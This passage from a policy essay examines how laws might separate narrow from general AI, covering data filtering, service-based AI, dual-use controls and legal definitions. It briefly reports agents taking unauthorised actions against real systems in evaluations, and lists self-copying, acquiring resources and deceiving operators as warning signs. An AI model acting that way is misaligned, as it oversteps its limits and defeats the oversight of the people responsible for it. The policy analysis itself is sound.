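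Who holds the weights also matters. The hospital rents access, so its staff cannot retrain the model, and the outside company can watch for misuse. If the company gave the hospital a copy, a technician could retrain it and undo the narrowing. A legal test of narrowness would have to account for how easily someone could undo the narrowing.

### Removing a capability or never teaching it

Fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about biological weapons leaves its knowledge of biology intact. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They measured this knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of facts that aren't harmful themselves but indicate the kind of knowledge a weapon-maker would need.

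The researchers listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining collection. A weaker filter used a small language model to recheck flagged documents in the final stage of training, and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the removed documents.

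The filtered models did poorly on the dangerous material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were originally trained on, and an attacker who used much more data might succeed. The models were also small, and their developers did not try to match the best models of that size, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on frontier models.

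A more basic weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

This weakness matters for the boundary between narrow and general AI because a model that can read an unfamiliar document and apply the information in it has one of the abilities that make a system general. Removing a topic from the training data doesn't remove that ability. The filtered models lacked knowledge of one area of biology but could still attempt everything else. Filtering may therefore be a good way to make a general model safer, but not to make it narrow. To get a narrow model, developers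 would have to remove nearly everything else from the training data, and at some point they would probably start removing material the model needs to learn the skill they wanted.

### General ability from narrow parts

A government could also keep every individual system narrow and still end up with general AI. Eric Drexler described how this might happen in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and called the idea Comprehensive AI Services.

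Drexler notes that companies already provide AI as services with limited tasks, such as translating text or recognising images. AI research also consists of tasks, including designing, testing and fixing networks. As services take over more of these tasks, people can develop new services faster. Eventually there would be a service for almost every task, including developing services for jobs nobody had automated before. The collection would then have general intelligence, although each service did only its own work. Drexler concludes that people would have little reason to build a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself.

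Something would have to match each request to the right service. Drexler suggests representing both as lists of numbers and comparing them, much as attention compares queries with keys. A common measure of similarity is

$$\text{similarity}(q,s)=\frac{q\cdot s}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

where $q$ represents the request and $s$ the service. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A request to find a fracture would score highly with the X-ray program and poorly with a translator. Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with gaps where nobody has built one yet.

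He supports this by pointing to how people organise difficult work. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who learn their subjects separately because most knowledge of one is of little use in the others. He also cites an early mixture-of-experts translation system, in which small networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning those roles. This example only partly supports his argument, because the specialists were parts of one model and developers trained them together.

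Drexler's services perform limited tasks but can draw on broad knowledge. He says a translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and he thinks it could apply all this safely because its task would still be to turn one text into another. A regulator would call the translator narrow if they judged it by its task, but might well call it general if they looked at what its underlying network could learn to do.

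The sharpest objections come from *Comments on CAIS* by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. He gave the example of writing his comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

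Ngo also thought that a single system would be more efficient than many separate services. People use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services needed similar abilities, it would make sense to build those abilities once. Systems that learn a whole task from data were already beating systems whose parts people designed by hand. And a service that combined all the others to carry out any request would need a broad understanding of the world. He thought that if it also pursued its own goals, it could use the other services to achieve them.

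Events since 2019 have mostly supported Ngo's view on efficiency. Companies now sell single models for writing, programming and analysis, and general models have overtaken specialised ones in the olympiad results. But Drexler was right that dividing the work helps. Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a second version of their model solved problems the first could not, while doubling the first one's attempts added little. *AutoFyn Technical Report* describes raising the IMO score of the model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0 by changing only the program that directed it. In both cases, though, the parts were general models or models closely related to one.

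*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies Drexler's idea to today's AI agents. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none general enough to count as AGI alone. These agents might work together inside an automated company or trade services in a market.

A law against building a general system would be hard to apply to such a patchwork. Ten companies could each sell a narrow agent and truthfully say they had built nothing general. The obvious party to regulate would be whoever connected the agents and sent them work. If Ngo is right, the program that does this must be able to understand almost any request, so it would probably be a general model itself and the law would already cover it.

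If a simple matching program is enough, as Drexler's tiles suggest, the collection could still do only the jobs for which somebody had built a service, unless one of the services could develop new ones. A government that wanted to prevent general AI from arising this way could leave the fracture detectors and translators alone and concentrate on automated AI development and on testing what large collections of services can do together.

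## What dual-use controls in other technologies show

Governments have often tried to restrict one part of a technology while leaving the rest in use. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and chlorine can disinfect drinking water or be used as a chemical weapon. Such technologies are called dual-use because they serve both an accepted purpose and one that regulators want to prevent. Controls on nuclear materials, chemicals, pathogens and encryption have had very different results, and the reasons help show when a law can effectively separate permitted uses of a technology from prohibited ones.

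### Dangerous narrow systems

"Dual-use" usually describes technologies with both civilian and military uses. AI systems can fall on either side of that divide whether they are narrow or general. A fracture detector and a missile's guidance program are both narrow, but only the second is part of a weapon. A general language model that drafts a hospital's discharge letters could also summarise intelligence reports for an army. A law that exempted all narrow AI would therefore exempt the guidance program. A law against military AI would not cover even the largest general models if only civilians used them.

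Narrow systems can be dangerous in civilian hands too. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers redirected a model that normally designed medicines to look for poisons. Within hours it had proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details. They didn't make or test any of the molecules, so the experiment shows how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but not whether the new candidates would work as poisons.

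These tools don't need a data centre. *HybridMolGen* (2026) describes a newer drug-design model whose developers acknowledge that the same method could produce toxic compounds. They filter its output for predicted toxicity, and they plan to release a version that runs in less than 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have, so that more universities can use it.

Biological design tools, which predict or design biological molecules such as proteins, raise a similar worry. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* claims that these tools have already changed the threat, but the incidents it lists, such as unlicensed laboratories and mistaken shipments of live anthrax, involved traditional biology.

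Most people use general models for harmless things like emails, homework and code. The case for restricting these models rests mainly on what more capable ones might do. A ban on general AI would not cover the drug-design model, and a rule against designing poisons would do little about a general system that escaped its developers' control, so a government worried about both risks would need two sets of rules.

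### Uranium and the 20 per cent line

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs typically use uranium with about 90 per cent. Raising the percentage is called enrichment, and regulators treat uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has long drawn the line at 20 per cent enrichment. Its first safeguards glossary, from 1980, classed uranium at or above that level as "direct-use material", according to an account quoted in Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, defines this as material that can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (turning one element into another). At lower enrichment,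 a bomb would need an impractically large mass of uranium. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also uses the 20 per cent line in *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. Its strictest category includes uranium enriched to at least that level if it contains 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235.

The 20 per cent line is somewhat arbitrary. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of other uranium for every kilogram of uranium-235, and enrichment removes that other uranium. At 4 per cent, 24 kilograms remain. At 20 per cent, 4 kilograms remain, and at 90 per cent about 0.1. A country that has reached 20 per cent has removed 97 per cent of what it would need to remove for a bomb. Some new reactors are meant to run on uranium just below the line, and Moore discusses an article by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists on whether this fuel could help a country build weapons. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms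 of uranium-235 as a significant quantity in material below 20 per cent, compared with 25 kilograms in material at or above it.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a measurable line would not have been enough. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons could keep civilian plants if they let IAEA inspectors in. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 military technologies, explains why countries accepted these intrusive inspections. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries, because few of them use nuclear technology.

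Few civilian users need uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and governments have reduced that number further by converting research reactors to less enriched fuel. The controls have still failed at times. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Chemical weapons and intent

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines lists with a test of purpose. Its three lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by their danger and their peaceful uses. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics.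 Companies can make as much phosgene as they like, but governments have to declare the larger plants, and inspectors can visit them.

No list can name every poison, so the convention also has a "general purpose criterion". It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but filling a bomb with it is illegal. Countries added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, but the criterion already made it illegal to use them as weapons.

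The test of type and quantity makes it harder to lie about intent. A laboratory could plausibly say that it keeps a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but not ten tonnes. The Mansfield Amendment had no such check. A law exempting narrow AI could include a similar test. A company that claimed to be building a tax assistant would have to explain why it trained the model on physics and poetry with $10^{26}$ operations. It might reply that good tax advice depends on broad training, and the experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that this could sometimes be true.

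Intent is also a poor test for general AI for another reason. The convention targets people who want to poison someone. A laboratory building general AI may sincerely want to cure diseases, but its critics fear that it will lose control of what it builds. A law based only on the developer's purpose would exempt this laboratory.

Inspections also had to protect commercial secrets. Few soldiers handle chemical weapons, but chemical companies supply much of the economy, and Vaynman and Volpe find that these companies pushed to limit what inspectors could see.

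### Reviewing research on pathogens

American rules on dangerous biology used to rely heavily on lists as well. In July 2026 the White House replaced them with a test based on the possible consequences of each project (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and if it aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species.

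The scientist in charge must first state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. If a federal agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee must also plan how to change the experiments so that they stay within what is permitted. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Each year it can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls outside the definition. Scientists whose work unexpectedly goes beyond what is permitted must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and their institutions can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for violations.

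This is close to Yampolskiy's proposed review boards, which would have looked for research that "may potentially lead" to AGI. The biology policy limits "potential" to outcomes that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes possible but highly unlikely ones. Experts can still disagree about what counts as non-trivial, but they know what they have to judge, and biologists have decades of experience with how pathogens behave. AI researchers have no comparable record of which projects lead to general AI.

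The new system has barely started. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, kept flagged projects paused until the agency had its own requirements in place. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts make a biological version of the collateral claim, warning that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

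The policy's reach also depends on federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed pathogens and toxins. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. A similar rule for AI would miss most frontier work because companies fund it.

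For narrow AI in biology, the White House treats designing an agent differently from making one. Scientists may use computers to design new biological agents unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology. The Treasury may go further. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes an October 2026 proposal to restrict American investment in foreign developers of certain technologies, including some computational biology tools.

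A separate policy from November 2026 controls the step from a design to a physical organism. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027, but private laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen.

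This approach leaves useful design software alone and controls something a weapon-maker needs. It would work less well for general AI, which can do a lot of damage without a laboratory, for example by breaking into computers. The nearest equivalent to the DNA supplier is probably the data centre that runs the model.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A computer that tried a million keys a second could try every 40-bit key in 13 days, but would need about $10^{25}$ years to try every 128-bit key.

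In the 1990s the United States generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, so that foreigners would get encryption that American intelligence could break. Freethink's *Governing AGI*, an essay on technology policy, says companies resisted maintaining separate versions for Americans and everyone else. The weaker standard therefore became the default worldwide, including in the United States. This account is slightly simplified, since Netscape, for example, offered Americans a stronger version of its browser, but getting it took extra trouble and many people used the weaker one.

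The limits didn't keep strong encryption from foreigners either. They could write their own, and in 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its code as a book, which anyone could take abroad and scan. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

Strong encryption was hard to control because it ran on the same computers as weak encryption and was almost as easy to copy, and because legitimate banks needed it as much as spies did. It was easy to define, since key length is even easier to measure than uranium enrichment.

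Companies' reluctance to make two versions could sometimes help a regulator. If a large market required safety testing for general models, developers might test every model they sold rather than keep a separate version for that market. But if a rule weakened a product, as the export limits did, the same reluctance would mean that customers in other markets got the weaker version too.

### What made the lines workable

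These four cases suggest five conditions that make it easier to restrict part of a technology:

1. Officials can measure the property that separates the permitted part from the restricted part.
2. The restricted activity needs a scarce input that they can track.
3. Ordinary uses fall well short of the line, so there is a gap between them and the dangerous ones.
4. Inspectors can check compliance without learning too many unrelated secrets.
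5. Few people have a legitimate reason to cross the line.

| Condition | Uranium | Chemical weapons | Pathogen research | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable property | Enrichment | Lists and quantities, plus a judgement of intent | Expert judgement | Key length |
| Scarce input | Enrichment plants | Some controlled chemicals | Secure laboratories, some DNA orders | None |
| Gap | Large for most reactors | Large for nerve agents, none for chlorine | Often small | None |
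| Inspectability | Good | Good, with protection for trade secrets | Self-reporting and audits | Poor |
| Few legitimate users above the line | Yes | Yes for Schedule 1 | Fairly few | No |

The chemical convention shows that a line can work without meeting every condition perfectly. Four cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters. Politics also mattered, since most governments wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

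### How far AI meets the conditions

Regulators can measure training compute, but nobody has a measure of generality comparable to enrichment for uranium. Two competent laboratories that test the same uranium will get nearly the same number, but two teams that test the same model may disagree because they asked different questions or because one tried harder to draw out its abilities. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent is also as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was in 1980, while better training methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can produce.

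The chips for a frontier training run are the closest thing AI has to an enrichment plant, because few companies can afford them and large clusters are hard to hide. But anyone who steals a trained model can copy it as easily as encryption software. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) therefore argues that inspectors need to detect a forbidden training run before it ends. A small drug-design model needs no scarce hardware, so inspectors could not detect the training of some of the most dangerous narrow systems by monitoring chips.

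The gap in compute between specialised scientific models and frontier general ones is surprisingly wide. The largest biology models have used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier models, whereas the uranium in a typical bomb is about 20 times as enriched as reactor fuel. However, companies sell general models in many sizes in between, and their customers often want the most capable one they can afford, while the operator of an ordinary power station has no use for bomb-grade uranium.

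Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart as it develops. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, which made limits on them easier to check. Satellites became harder to tell from weapons. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and several attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed. AI for mathematics has similarly become harder to separate from general AI, since general models have replaced many of the specialised systems, while weather models are still easy to tell from chatbots.

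Arms control experts are most pessimistic about inspection. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread, so inspectors would have to see a great deal and would learn too much. But a limit on very large training runs would apply to armies and companies alike, and inspectors wouldn't need to know what either planned to use the model for.

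Daley is more hopeful about monitoring large training runs, because a training cluster is a physical installation that uses a lot of power. He considers an agreement, more modest than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare runs above a certain size. Even these declarations could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power or how a company organises its research. Each side would share less for fear of spying, which would make the other suspicious and lead it to demand more information.

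Daley compares this to the test-ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, the United States wanted seven, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. For AI, Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only the answer to the agreed question and lets the inspected side check what was collected, though he says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

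Exempting narrow AI from a compute limit would add to the problem, because inspectors would then need to see a model's data or test the model, as well as measure the size of the training run.

The number of legitimate AI users above the line depends on whom the law regulates. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a rule on training would resemble the uranium controls, at least until falling costs let many more developers train them. Hundreds of millions of people use the finished models, mostly for ordinary purposes, so a rule against using them would face the same problem as the limits on encryption. Governments could reduce the need for general models by paying for good narrow substitutes, much as they converted research reactors to less enriched fuel, but this would be hardest in fields where the best narrow tools are made from general models.

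## How laws define generality

No instrument can measure a model's generality, so lawmakers regulating general AI have to describe it in words or choose a measurable proxy, and the European Union has done both.

### The European definition

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can do "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently and that companies can build into many different products. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or what counts as one task, so translating among ten languages could count as one task or as ninety, one for each pair and direction.

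The European Commission, which enforces these rules, tried to make the definition usable in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission says it can't give a precise list of tasks because general models vary too much in what they can do and how people use them. It instead offers an "indicative criterion", under which a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

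The compute figure comes from an explanatory passage in the AI Act about models with at least a billion parameters. The Act expects such models to be general if they learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the data supply their own answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with a billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP after

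$$D \approx \frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or about 17 trillion. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set the figure at $10^{22}$, which the same model would reach after 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of those the law should cover.

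The condition about output can separate models that took similar amounts of compute to train. GPT-3 and the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B are two such models, but only GPT-3 writes language. The European Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

The guidelines then give examples of specialised models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that forecast the weather or play chess or video games are outside the category because they can't generate language or turn text into pictures. A speech transcriber is harder to classify because it produces text, so it meets both parts of the criterion. The guidelines still exclude it if transcribing is all it can do competently. The same rule applies to models that read text aloud, compose songs or produce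 sound effects.

In one example, the guidelines treat a model for sharpening low-resolution images as meeting the output condition, although it does not quite fit the criterion because it starts from a picture and not from text. They still exclude the model as too narrow, which is the sensible result. Conversely, a model trained with less than $10^{23}$ FLOP is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

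The number is therefore enough to decide the easy cases, but the harder ones depend on the wording of Article 3(63). The makers of a transcription model, for example, have to judge for themselves whether it can do anything else. The guidelines can't settle the question, because they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

A mistake would do fairly little harm, however. The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If an official wrongly classified a transcription model as general-purpose, its makers would have more paperwork but could go on selling it, whereas a ban that used the same definition would force them to stop.

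The criterion doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists no revision, although officials have said they may use benchmarks (standard tests) in future. The main change was that the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, including with fines, on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

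### Definitions elsewhere

Few other governments have tried to define generality. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of frontier models. It found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related category in 17 of the jurisdictions. Just over two thirds of the definitions didn't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

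Many definitions instead described what a system produces. The most common term was "generative AI", which appeared in 27 definitions, while "general-purpose AI" appeared in only 8. A definition based on output is easy to apply, but it can include narrow systems and exclude general ones. Schwab and colleagues point out that Singapore's framework would cover a small tool that generates content but not a general model that generates none.

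Precise definitions matter most in binding law, but only 5 of the 20 binding laws and regulations in the study defined the class of AI in question, compared with nearly half of the strategies, guidance and other non-binding documents. Only the definition in the European AI Act included all six features that the researchers looked for, but they had based their list partly on the Act, so this is not independent evidence that its definition is the best. The study also left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

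Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions, only the European Union and South Korea attach duties to a measurable property of the model itself, and their thresholds differ. The European Union sets its threshold for systemic risk at $10^{25}$ FLOP, though a developer can try to prove that its model is an exception. South Korea's threshold is $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, so it would face the stricter European duties but fall outside the Korean category.

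Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, they would go from one threshold to the other in about 18 months, so the gap between the two laws matters most to developers some way behind the leaders. Korea's extra conditions could also exclude some models above $10^{26}$ FLOP. A model might leave the category only because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was just as capable as before.

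An American draft bill instead describes what it excludes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, drafted in 2026, would require developers of AI chatbots to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The bill defines a chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended questions and composes answers its developer didn't fully determine in advance. It exempts a service that gives only "contextualized replies" and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

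The customer-service chatbot built on a large language model may not count as "unable" to respond on other topics, because a persistent customer may be able to get a poem or a recipe out of it. On a strict reading, the exemption then doesn't apply. A court might read the word more loosely and exempt any chatbot that normally declines such requests. Under either reading, the test applies to the service that customers use, regardless of how general the underlying language model is.

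### Four kinds of test

These laws and drafts combine several criteria for deciding what to regulate: how many tasks a system performs, what its seller intends it for, what it can do and what harm it might cause.

Counting tasks is closest to the ordinary meaning of "general". It correctly classifies xTrimoPGLM-100B as narrow, since the model is enormous but works only on proteins. But it would misclassify a program that could only play two hundred video games as general if a court counted each game as a separate task. The European guidelines avoid this by treating chess or video games as a narrow set of tasks, but someone still has to decide which tasks are similar enough to group together.

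The AI Act uses intended purpose to define a separate category of "high-risk" systems, which includes many used in hiring, policing and border control. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a system can fall into this category before anyone has used it. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* adds that the provider is responsible for describing the purpose clearly. A test like this works well for a fracture detector, which is only useful for X-rays, but it would misclassify a tax assistant as narrow even if it were built on the world's most powerful general model.

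Under the draft guidance, several systems that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. A law on general AI could apply the same rule to a group of narrow agents that one company runs together. The rule would be harder to apply to agents that belong to different companies and trade services in a market.

A test based on measured capability doesn't depend on how a product is labeled. It would classify the customer-service chatbot correctly if testers could remove the instructions and examine the underlying model. But it can miss abilities that a little more training would bring out. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics during reinforcement learning, so a regulator who tested the model only before that training would have badly underestimated it.

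Finally, a law can classify systems by what would happen if they failed or someone misused them. The draft European guidance already does this for some products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component even if its maker describes it only as a way to save energy, because a fault could cause an explosion or fill a home with carbon monoxide. But this test sorts systems by danger, and narrow systems can be dangerous too. It might cover the drug-design model that suggested chemical weapons, which could help a government reduce that risk but would not help it separate narrow AI from general AI.

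### Three systems under the four tests

The examples here are a speech transcriber that its developer trained from scratch, a coding agent and a medical assistant. The coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. The medical assistant is a general model instructed to answer doctors' questions about their patients. For the outcome test, the example law covers any system that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

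| Test | Speech transcriber | Coding agent | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Narrow | Depends on whether programming is one task | Narrow as a product, general as a model |
| Intended purpose | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Measured capability | Narrow | General | General if testers can reach the underlying model |
| Outcome | Not covered | Disputed | Product probably not covered, underlying model disputed |

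The transcriber would be a problem only if the law covered lesser harms, such as a patient's death from a wrongly transcribed drug dose.

The tests' results differ most for the coding agent. Its seller can honestly say it has one purpose, but software runs power stations, banks and AI research, so an agent that programs well can affect almost anything. People disagree about whether such agents could cause a catastrophe, but there is some evidence of smaller failures. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

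Whether the medical assistant counts as general AI depends on whether the law classifies the product or the underlying model. The AI Act defines general-purpose models and the systems built from them separately. The model's developer has the duties attached to general-purpose models, and a company that adapts the model takes on those duties only if it modifies the model significantly. Definitions elsewhere are often unclear on this point. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues found, half describe a model, and most of the rest don't specify whether they mean a model or a finished system. A court applying one of these ambiguous definitions might have to decide whether the hospital's supplier had built a general AI or only bought access to one.

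### Bans defined by the outcome they fear

Some campaigners want to ban AGI, which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The legal objection is that regulators need to act before the harm occurs, since no one could enforce the law after extinction, but this definition includes no features they could look for in advance.

Other laws deal with this by forbidding an earlier step. European regulators can fine a company for protecting personal data badly even if no one has stolen any. An international agreement on missile exports covers rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever the exporter intends. On this view, a ban on AGI should list warning signs that inspectors can test for, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers, acquire money and computing power or systematically deceive its operators.

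The objection also concerns how companies behave. Multinationals employ lawyers to find tax arrangements that follow the wording of a law but defeat its purpose, and some treat fines as a business expense. A government can tolerate some tax avoidance, but a ban meant to prevent extinction might fail completely if one company found a way around it.

Deciding whether an AI system "could lead to extinction" requires a prediction, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for the catastrophe. Officials can apply an outcome test to a gas appliance in advance because engineers know how a faulty burner produces carbon monoxide. Experts don't agree on how, or whether, an AI system might cause human extinction, and without agreed evidence, two honest regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

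Supporters of a ban on AGI can also reply that a slogan doesn't have to be a legal definition. Americans campaigned to ban "assault weapons", a phrase with no exact meaning, and the law that Congress passed in 1994 named particular guns, listed features and restricted magazines holding more than ten rounds. Campaigners against AGI could likewise leave the details to drafters. But critics of the 1994 law complained that many of the listed features concerned a gun's appearance, and that equally powerful hunting rifles remained legal. A precise list of AI capabilities could similarly leave out the one that mattered.

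A law that lists what it bans can guard against gaps in the list by adding a general rule, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Since 2013 British tax law has had a similar rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax benefits of abusive schemes even if the schemes follow the letter of the law. An AI law could ban specified capabilities and any deliberate attempt to build an equivalent system by other means. Companies would have less to gain from searching for gaps, but they would have to trust officials to use the general rule fairly.

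Another proposal reverses the burden of proof, so that a system counts as AGI unless its developer can show that it isn't capable enough. Taken literally, this would cover even a pocket calculator until its developer showed that. A law could avoid most of these absurd cases with simple exclusions, such as exempting every design in use before a certain date and models below a certain size. New, large models would still be hard cases, because nobody yet knows how to prove that one lacks a dangerous ability.

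Current law contains very little of the precise list of capabilities that the objection calls for. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concerned how people use AI, 24 concerned what a system can do and 13 concerned a harmful result. None set a level of capability at which the prohibition would take effect, and more than half did not specify who would detect a violation. Drafters of a ban would have to work out most of these details themselves.

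### How much vagueness a law can tolerate

Laws often use vague categories, such as murder and manslaughter. People can usually tell which category their conduct falls into, and judges decide the unclear cases. Generality is no vaguer than many of these categories, and people can tell a weather model from a chatbot without a better definition of it.

Courts mostly settle doubtful cases after something has gone wrong, and they can tolerate some mistakes. But a ban on dangerous AI has to get the important cases right beforehand. It also needs penalties heavy enough to deter rich companies, perhaps including prison, and heavier penalties require clearer wording. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

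Governments could reduce this problem by reviewing very large training runs before they begin. The developer would describe the model and its data, and the regulator would say whether the law allowed the run. The rule could remain somewhat vague, because developers would not risk prison by misreading it. This is practical while only a few companies train frontier models, but it would be much harder if thousands of small firms had to ask.

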